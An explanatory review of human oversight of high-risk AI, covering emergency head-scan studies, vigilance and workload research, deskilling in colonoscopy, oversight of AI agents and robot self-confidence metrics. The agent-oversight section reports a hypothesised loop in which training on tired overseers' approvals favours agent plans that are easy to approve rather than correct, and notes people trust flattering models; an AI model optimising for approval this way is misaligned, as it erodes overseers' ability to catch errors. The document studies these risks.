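# Human oversight of high-risk AI and the workload of the overseer

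## What human oversight of AI is

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. People called overseers do this work in medicine, transport, weapons and public administration, where a wrong output can injure someone or violate their rights. Overseers have limited attention, and much of the research on oversight concerns how best to use it.

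In a common case from emergency medicine, a patient has a CT scan of the head after a fall. A computer program analyzes the images for bleeding inside the skull, outlines suspicious regions and gives a probability that blood is present. A radiologist reads the same images, with the program's marks available, and writes the report that guides treatment. Sometimes the program makes an error and marks nothing, although a thin layer of blood lies against the bone. If the radiologist sees the blood and reports it, this intervention gets the patient treatment that the program alone would have delayed.

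*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) counted such errors in routine practice. ICH is intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. Two experts re-examined 3,409 head scans from 67 medical organizations in Moscow, which used three commercial programs, and 1,101 of the scans showed a bleed. The programs missed 45 bleeds, all of which the radiologists caught. The programs also raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists wrongly reported a bleed only four times. But the radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the programs had marked. They could have looked at those marks but were not required to.

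The study has two weaknesses. The experts could see both the programs' results and the radiologists' reports when they decided what each scan showed, which may have influenced their judgments. The study also had no comparison group of radiologists working without the programs, so its figures do not show how much the programs helped.

### Definition and demands

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organization has given someone the job and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a wrong report is not performing oversight in this sense. The overseer monitors the system by comparing its behavior and outputs with a standard, such as a performance threshold, a law or a professional norm,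 then judges the risk and decides whether to act. Acting may mean correcting one output, stopping the system or passing the case to someone else.

One person can be both the user of a system and its overseer, as the radiologist is, and the two roles can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manager who uses a hiring program to find the best candidates and also has to correct its unfairness. If the only way to do that is to invite candidates it ranks lower, the manager has a reason not to.

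Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last.

The least demanding form of oversight is handover, in which a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If the scan program crashes, the radiologist reads the images unaided. Even handover requires situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. An air traffic controller who loses a computer system takes over aircraft already in flight, whereas a radiologist can start reading a scan from the beginning.

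Error detection is harder because the machine keeps running and its wrong outputs look much like its right ones. The overseer has to find the wrong ones and decide whether to override them. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection task in which evidence of a problem accumulates until it is strong enough to justify intervening. An overseer who intervenes on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs.

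The most demanding goal is synergy, where the person and the machine together perform better than either would alone. To achieve this, the overseer has to correct the machine's errors and accept its correct outputs, including those that contradict the overseer's first impression. The Moscow radiologists did better than the programs, but there was no group that worked unaided, so we cannot tell whether they also did better than they would have alone.

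Research from Stockholm suggests how much synergy could improve detection. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three programs on the head scans of 3,902 emergency patients, 176 of whom had a bleed. The programs found between 61% and 90% of the bleeds, and the first human reader, usually a radiologist in training, found 86%. Adding the best program's correct marks to that reader's findings would raise the figure to 96%, about the same as the 95.5% that a second, fully qualified reader achieved. This calculation assumes that the reader accepts every correct mark and dismisses every false one, but in the 12 missed bleeds in Moscow, radiologists did not act on a correct mark.

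*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reports a similar result from an experiment in which radiologists and less specialized readers judged 50 head-scan cases with and without AI advice. Ignoring good advice harmed the readers' performance more than following bad advice did. An overseer who distrusts all AI output may therefore do well at error detection but still fail at synergy.

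### What the overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions a person must meet to be able to reduce risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet all four to a degree that suits the context.

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from its output. A worker beside a factory robot lacks it if the stop button is broken. So does an official whose objections the organization routinely ignores. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" because they only seem to give the person influence.

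Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and choose an action that reduces it. A physician with little experience of a disease may have full authority to overrule a diagnostic program but be unable to tell when its diagnosis is wrong.

Self-control here means the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. This person has a working stop button and a screen that shows everything, but is not really paying attention. Severe lack of sleep can have the same result.

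Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees an AI that ranks university applicants could override it whenever it ranks people of color highly. This overseer has the power, knowledge and self-control to reduce the risk, but uses them to make the outcome worse.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, an organization that gives someone a stop button that does not work cannot fairly blame that person for a resulting accident, whatever the law decides.

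Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, judge oversight by the harm it prevents. Where serious errors are rare, an organization might wait years before it had enough accidents to compare, whereas it can test a stop button or an overseer's knowledge now. The weakness of the four conditions is that Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough for a given job.

### Fatigue and overload

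Cognitive workload is the share of a person's limited attention and memory that a task takes up. Too much work can undermine oversight by causing fatigue or overload, which have different remedies.

Fatigue weakens an overseer's self-control, making it harder to stay focused on the task. Epistemic access then suffers too, because a less attentive overseer knows less about the situation. Sterz and colleagues add that exhaustion can weaken the intention to do the job properly.

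Overload directly reduces epistemic access, even for an overseer who is well rested and cares about the work. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into stages: the right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If forty alerts fill a screen, the important one is available but the overseer may never notice it. Time pressure also reduces epistemic access, because an overseer with a few seconds to answer a warning may not have time to understand it. If the option to override lasts only a split second, the overseer loses causal power too.

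Rest helps a tired overseer but does little for one who faces more alerts than anyone could read. That overseer needs fewer alerts or a better way to sort them.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues suspect that fatigue and heavy workload contributed to the Moscow radiologists' 12 missed bleeds, most of which were small, and they attribute one of the misses to probable haste. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because their analysis did not account for the radiologists' experience or the time of the reading.

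### Approving, watching and supervising from a distance

How much attention oversight takes depends heavily on when the person has to act. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, summarizes a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg set out the usual terms. A human in the loop approves the machine's output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the machine as it acts by itself and can interrupt it.

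The arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The action goes ahead if the person is on the loop, but not if they are in the loop. An inattentive person in the loop therefore causes delay or approves without looking, while an inattentive person on the loop lets errors through without any visible sign.

A single device can combine in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. The system adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, often while the user sleeps, and the user can suspend it at any time, so the user is on the loop. For meals, the user is in the loop because the system only recommends a dose, which the user accepts or changes.

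Remote supervision adds another difficulty. A working group at the 2025 seminar considered a remote overseer responsible for a fleet of driverless vehicles. The overseer does not watch the vehicles continuously. Each vehicle makes its own time-critical decisions and calls the overseer when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. The overseer, who was busy with something else, then has to work out from limited information where the vehicle is, why it called and what it could do next. Several vehicles may call at once. This arrangement requires less of the overseer's attention between calls, but it relies on the vehicle to detect when it needs help. It also requires a safe state for the vehicle to enter if no human answers in time, and the group questioned whether such a state always exists.

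Overseers also need not look at everything. As Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out, monitoring can cover every output or only a selected sample.

### What "high-risk" means

In ordinary use, "high-risk" describes uses of AI where an error could seriously harm someone's health, safety or basic rights. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a program that seldom errs can still be high-risk if its errors kill people. The term applies to the use and not to the underlying technology. Software that looks for blood in a brain scan poses a good deal of danger, even though similar software poses little when it recognizes shapes in holiday photographs.

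The harm need not be physical. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a program that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. These applicants may then receive lower scores than they deserve. The European Union's AI Act has its own definition of high-risk systems and requires human oversight of them.

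Oversight is only one of the protections that high-risk AI systems need. Participants in the 2025 seminar described it as the last layer of risk reduction, which depends on the others. Better design or testing leaves fewer errors for the overseer to find.

### The cost of another check

More checking makes a high-risk system safer as long as the overseer can still attend to each check. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of a machine's outputs are wrong. An overseer who reviews 100 outputs and recognizes 90% of the errors will catch 1.8 errors on average. If the same person has to review 300 outputs in the same time and recognizes only 25% of the errors, the average falls to 1.5. The additional checks also make the original ones less effective, so the first 100 outputs now yield only 0.5 catches on average. In general, the expected number of errors caught is the number of checks times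 the error rate times the chance of recognizing an error. Review capacity is the number of cases a person can judge in a period before their chance of recognizing an error begins to fall.

The head-scan studies indicate how rare errors can be among apparently clean scans. In Moscow, the programs found no bleed in 2,060 scans, but 45 of those scans contained one, so a radiologist had to read about 46 apparently clean scans for each missed bleed. In Stockholm, where bleeds were much rarer, the best program missed 17 in 3,704 apparently clean scans, or one in 218. A better machine leaves fewer errors to find, but the overseer also goes through longer stretches in which nothing is wrong, which is when attention drifts.

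False alarms also take up attention. In one evaluation covered by the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* for brain bleeds, a false alarm lengthened the median reading time by 1 minute 14 seconds. At that rate, the 293 false alarms in Moscow would have added roughly six hours to radiologists' reading time.

In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 22 of 65 radiologists agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the AI tool's benefits. Only 12 found the false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable. Just two said they trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression, which is when a second opinion could correct a mistake.

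## How supervising a machine loads the person who does it

Workload depends on the person as well as the task. A rested expert may cope with more false alarms than a tired novice can, but nobody's capacity is large. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) put the limit of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, at roughly four items when the person can't rehearse them. They write that beyond this limit, thinking collapses rather than slowing down.

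A machine's help can add to its operator's workload. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes a study in which a system performed worse when its operator had a computer aid. The operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer.

### Measuring workload

The most familiar questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the full version, the person also looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, weighted by how many times the person picked each scale.

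The questionnaire relies on memory and gives one score for the whole task, so it can miss a short burst of intense work in an otherwise quiet hour. People also can't report what they failed to notice, so an overseer who has stopped checking properly may honestly report low effort and good performance.

Another method is to give the person a second task and treat performance on it as a sign of spare capacity. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a 1958 experiment of this kind by the psychologist Jenkins. Participants watched a clocklike dial for occasional double steps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they answered the flashes more slowly and missed more double steps. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. But the second task uses up some of the attention it is supposed to measure.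 A slow answer also has more than one possible cause, since Jenkins's participants slowed down even though the work had not become harder.

Bodily signals can indicate workload without interrupting the work. The pupils widen with mental effort, and heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall. But pupils also respond to light, and breathing, movement and fear also affect the heartbeat. According to Conklin and colleagues, laboratory systems that combine several bodily signals estimate workload with over 90% accuracy, but they need eye trackers and sensors worn on the body, which a submarine crew on watch would not accept.

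Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the crew's workload from data the submarine already records. For example, more than 15 nearby vessels on the tracking display, or three or more maneuvers in an hour, would count as high load. This avoids the sensors but treats everyone in the room alike, whether rested or exhausted. They have not tested whether the estimate predicts how well people review alerts.

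### Overload

People with too many things to check start leaving some out. Conklin and colleagues cite the security company Vectra AI, which reports that teams defending computer networks receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and regard 83% as false alarms. That would leave about 760 genuine alerts a day, and a team that chose alerts at random would not get to about 510 of them.

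In practice, people decide which alerts to ignore by their type. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician whose screen lists a detected intrusion alongside alerts about outdated printer software and a nearly full disk. Some alerts never clear because they result from how the system was installed. The technician learns which types are almost always harmless and closes them without reading. This is reasonable given how those alerts have turned out before, but it means the technician can miss a real attack that appears under a familiar heading. Hospitals have a similar problem. Between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid, and nurses in intensive care can face 350 alarms per bed per day. Staff who hear so many false alarms respond more slowly to real ones.

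Overload can also narrow attention. Moderate stress helps performance, but severe stress can fix a person's attention on one source of information, so that they miss a warning elsewhere on the screen. Unlike an operator who closes alerts unread, they do not know that they missed anything, and colleagues may see no outward sign of trouble.

### Underload and the vigilance decrement

Too little activity also causes errors. During the Second World War, British airmen searched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the airmen were well trained and motivated but missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

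Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how participants watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step per second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in 100 movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

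Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break restored it completely. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the message arrived. Warning people to be especially alert at a certain time made no difference.

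Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have reproduced it. *The vigilance decrement* shows results from three laboratories that each presented about 30 targets an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. The National Academies chapter reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

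These findings apply most directly to people who watch for something that seldom happens, and less well to people whose work is varied. When participants in experiments monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours, their performance declined little or not at all, although they still missed many signals. Practice can also help. In a 1981 study, participants who had practiced a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, performed steadily throughout the session.

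### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people found a higher proportion of them but also raised more false alarms.

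Signal detection theory explains how both can rise together. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from a non-target, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of targets detected, F is the share of non-targets wrongly reported, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A person who starts requiring more evidence lowers both H and F while d′ stays the same.

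Becoming stricter makes sense when targets are rare. Suppose that a fraction p of a machine's outputs are wrong. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the overseer should intervene only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 1.8 when 36% of outputs are wrong and 49 when 2% are. For a hypothetical overseer with a d′ of 2, the best possible detection rate under this rule is 76% in the first case and 17% in the second, although the overseer is equally able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones in both. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the same overseer should catch 84% of errors even when only 2% of outputs are wrong, but would also raise a false alarm on 16% of the correct outputs.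 An organization that wants its overseers to catch rare errors therefore has to accept many needless interventions, and criticizing people for each one teaches them to miss errors.

Psychologists still disagree about whether the vigilance decrement is also mostly a change of criterion. Baddeley and Colquhoun found that d′ stayed constant as their sessions went on, while people became stricter. Mackworth and Taylor had found a clear fall in d′ in 1963 with versions of the clock test. Another possibility is that people stop looking for a while, which reduces both correct detections and false alarms and is hard to tell apart from the other explanations. The answer affects the remedy, because a different balance of rewards might help someone who has become too strict but would do little for someone who is daydreaming.

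Both the number of correct outputs and the share of wrong ones affect how well an overseer detects errors. People detect fewer targets when items come faster, even if the proportion of targets stays the same. People who train with frequent targets do better later, whether targets are then common or rare. This supports adding known errors to an overseer's work. But Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting the computer.

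### Bainbridge's argument

Most vigilance experiments last no more than a few hours. Bainbridge considered what happens over years to people whose work a machine has taken over, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

She argues that engineers automate whatever they can, which leaves the human operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks and the job of watching the machine.

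An operator who only monitors a machine stops practicing manual control. An experienced operator adjusting a plant by hand can bring the output smoothly to its new level with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Such skills of timing and judgment fade without use, so an expert who has been a monitor for long enough may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The first generation of monitors still has skills from years of manual work, but the next generation will not have had that practice.

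The operator also loses track of the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over from a machine in seconds has no time for this and must act on very little information.

The machine hands over control when something has gone wrong and the usual actions will not work. Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs to be more skilled and under less load than average. But automation has made the operator less skilled, and clumsy control creates more work.

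Just watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, says that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a source of information for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Automatic alarms can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator write down readings does not solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

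Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act. She suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She favors automatic shutdown where stopping the machine is simple and inexpensive.

The paper is a few pages of reasoning with no experiment of its own. Its argument is strongest where a person has to take over a process that cannot stop, such as a flight. It is weaker for a radiologist who still reads every scan, because that radiologist keeps practicing and can judge the machine's output against the image. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, extends the argument to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The argument fits this lawyer better than the radiologist, because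 the lawyer no longer practices writing contracts, but the article has no measurements of lawyers' skills.

### Situation awareness under automation

Bainbridge's operators arrived early and so gained what is now called situation awareness. Human-factors researchers call its loss under automation the "out-of-the-loop" problem. The person goes from acting on a process to receiving information about it, and so understands less of what is going on.

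Eye tracking provides some evidence from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. AI programs can mark suspected polyps on the live video. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors moved their eyes a shorter distance across the screen and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps when such a program was running. This suggests that they did less of the searching themselves, but a shorter path could also come from a more efficient search. Eye tracking also measures only where people look, not what they understand or expect to happen next.

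### Measured skill loss

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI also comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centers, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers introduced an AI program at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date, so the study could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the program arrived with that in the three months after.

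The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a type of polyp that can turn into cancer). It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the result could have other causes. Doctors were not randomly assigned to AI exposure, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may have found fewer adenomas because they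 were tired or hurried. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so this explanation remains possible.

With the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below their unaided rate before they began using it. Their skills may have declined so far that the program only partly made up for the loss, or the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

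The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists, while for the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell most at centers where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognize a polyp within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the program. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the job when a machine reliably does one part,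 and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the ability to work without the machine. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors improved at anything else. In their reply to this and other letters, the study's leaders described their work as hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

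| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69. However, the two measures differ, and the trial had only six experienced doctors.

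Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The harm may therefore be temporary and fade after doctors stop using AI. Even temporary harm would matter for oversight, because a person who takes over from a failing machine has usually been relying on it until that moment, as the Polish doctors had.

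A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence for lasting skill loss in medicine is therefore still weak.

### Overseeing AI agents

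AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little human direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to the people who supervise these agents. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

An agent's user usually has to oversee it as well. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than the user can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. To follow all this properly, the user must keep the agent's goal, current state and earlier steps in mind and anticipate what each new step might do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users respond by taking shortcuts, and that approval fatigue makes them pay less attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that would have kept users' skills fresh.

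They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly, and if the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favor plans that are easy to approve. The next agent's plans then give its overseer even less reason to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever what people approve differs from what is correct.

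Mitchell and colleagues did not measure any overseer's decline in this position paper. They draw on other people's research, some of it closely related. In one study, experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This supports the claim that overseers take shortcuts, but it does not show that they had once been more careful or that supervising agents made them worse.

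Other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which brain recordings showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But those people were using AI to do a task, not checking its work, and a change in brain activity during a task is not a lasting loss of ability. The feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential", is also an inference. Research they cite does show that people prefer and trust AI models that flatter them, which makes part of the loop plausible. Nobody has yet studied the whole cycle from tired overseers to a worse agent.

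Mitchell and colleagues reject the comparison between agents and search engines, which others use to argue that people will adapt to agents too. A search engine returns documents for a person to judge, they reply, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as they happen. That is a real difference in workload, but it doesn't establish that people can't adapt. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues respond that reading these takes the same attention that is already scarce.

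One of their proposals could also test the thesis. An organization would plant errors in an agent's output and record how many the overseer catches. If the catch rate fell over several months among people who supervise agents, but not among similar people who still do the work themselves, that would be direct evidence of decline. The planted errors would have to stay about equally common and equally hard to spot throughout, since people miss more errors when errors are rare.

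## How a machine estimates its own competence

An overseer could pay much less attention to a machine that recognized when it was likely to fail and called for help only then. If a delivery robot failed on 5 of every 100 trips and predicted perfectly which trips those would be, its supervisor would get five calls and could do other work during the other 95 trips.

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) defines self-assessment as a robot's ability to predict, estimate or measure how well it can do a particular task in particular surroundings. A robot that overestimates its ability may drive into terrain it can't handle. One that underestimates its ability calls on a person to drive when it could have driven itself, and these needless calls take up attention just as false alarms do.

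Engineers have several simple ways to detect trouble, but each has limits. They can train a program to recognize failing behavior, but it needs examples of failure, which may be impossible to collect. They can monitor a robot's physical condition, but a robot with a worn wheel may still meet its deadline. They can also check whether the assumptions behind the design still hold, but a complex robot depends on too many to list, and violating one may only change the odds of success. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, add a second assessment, which judges whether the robot's first prediction of success or failure is correct.

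### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) present Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework that splits self-assessment into five factors, each covering a different reason why a machine might fail. They developed it for machines that plan with a Markov decision process, a model of the situations a machine can be in, the actions available, the probability of each result and the rewards. A program called a solver uses the model to work out a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation.

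Their main example is a delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network before a pursuer catches it.

| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the delivery vehicle | Working version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the machine turn the user's instructions into the right task? | The supervisor's preferences are unclear | No |
| Model quality | Does the machine's model match the real world? | The model divides space and time too coarsely | Yes |
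| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough for the task? | The solver examines too few possible futures | Yes |
| Expected outcome | Are the likely results acceptable? | The supervisor shortens the deadline | Yes |
| Past experience | How did the machine do on similar tasks? | The vehicle did badly on the same roads before | No |

Israelsen and colleagues built working measures of expected outcome and solver quality. For solver quality, they use a learned model to predict how well a policy will perform in different settings, then compare the prediction with a required standard. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) presents a working measure of model quality, as part of an algorithm described below. The remaining two factors are harder to turn into formulas. Without a measure of alignment, the vehicle could be highly confident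 of completing a task that its supervisor never meant to give it.

The factors also affect one another. Modeling the roads in more detail improves model quality, but the solver then needs more time to find a good policy. If it doesn't get that time, solver quality falls.

A low score can reflect a hard task rather than a fault in the machine. Israelsen and colleagues gave the vehicle the best possible policy and tried it on three road layouts. In one, it could not reach the goal without being captured, so its confidence was as low as possible. The score was higher in layouts with more escape routes. A supervisor who took over in the first layout would presumably have done no better, so a call for help is useful only if the person can do something the machine can't.

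Factorized Machine Self-Confidence reports a machine's confidence to people but does not change how the machine behaves. Competence-aware systems, which Basich and colleagues described in 2020, learn from experience how much they can do alone and adjust their level of autonomy to match.

### Scoring outcomes against a standard

A planning machine calculates the average reward it expects, but that average can be high even when there is a small chance of disaster. Israelsen and colleagues therefore simulate the task many times and compare the whole spread of results with a minimum standard that a person chooses.

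Conlon and colleagues apply this method to a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal within 60 seconds of driving. A simulator predicts ten journeys from the robot's current position. The confidence score depends on how far each predicted time falls inside or outside the limit:

U = average of (60 − time + 1), counting late journeys as zero

L = average of (time − 60), counting journeys within the limit as zero

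confidence = U / (U + L)

The extra 1 in the first line gives some credit to a journey that takes exactly 60 seconds. The 2024 paper prints the last step without a logarithm, which would keep the score at 0.5 or above. The version here follows Israelsen and colleagues but is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are five simulated times instead of ten: 45, 50, 55, 58 and 70 seconds. The four journeys within the limit contribute 16, 11, 6 and 3, so U is 36 / 5 = 7.2. The late one contributes 10, so L is 10 / 5 = 2. The confidence score is 7.2 / 9.2, or 0.78. Conlon and colleagues present scores to the operator in words, with "very good confidence" for anything from 0.75 up.

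Now suppose the slowest journey takes 100 seconds instead of 70. L rises to 8 and the score drops to 0.47, displayed as "fair confidence", even though four journeys out of five still finish in time. The score reflects how badly the robot might fail as well as how often. That makes sense if being very late is much worse than being slightly late, but it also means a score of 0.78 is not a 78% chance of success. Israelsen and colleagues give a more extreme case, with equal chances of gaining 25 points and losing 5. It scores 0.83 on the same scale, although it fails half the time.

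They also describe a simpler ratio, which divides the chance of meeting the standard by the chance of missing it and ignores the size of the margins. It can be converted to an ordinary probability, so it suits tasks that either succeed or fail.

### Detecting change during the task

A score calculated before a journey soon goes out of date if debris blocks the route. Repeating the simulations to update it is slow. In simulated tests by Conlon and colleagues, each full assessment took 46 seconds on average, most of the time allowed for the drive. They therefore use a quick check, which takes about 0.003 seconds, to decide when a full assessment is worthwhile.

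The check compares what the robot observes with what the simulator predicted for that moment. It uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all the results that were less likely than the one observed. An index near 1 means that the observation was among the most likely, and an index near 0 means that almost anything else would have been less surprising. When the predictions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the index for an observation x is

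SI = 2 × (1 − Φ(|x − μ| / σ)),

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a value. For example, suppose the simulator predicts that after ten seconds the robot will have traveled 5 meters, with a standard deviation of 1 meter. If the robot has traveled 4.5 meters, the index is 0.62 and nothing seems wrong. If it has stopped at 3 meters, the index is 0.046.

*Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) extends the exact calculation to several related measurements at once. In a simulated spacecraft maneuver, the index indicated how well the craft was following its required orbit.

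The full algorithm of Conlon and colleagues has these steps:

1. Before the task, simulate it several times and store the predicted position for each moment.
2. Score the simulated outcomes against the required standard and report the result to the operator.
3. During the task, calculate the surprise index every second for each measurement of interest, and keep the lowest value.
4. If that value is below a threshold, simulate the rest of the task from the current position, including any obstacles the robot has detected. Store the new predictions and report the new score.
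5. Otherwise, carry on without a new report.

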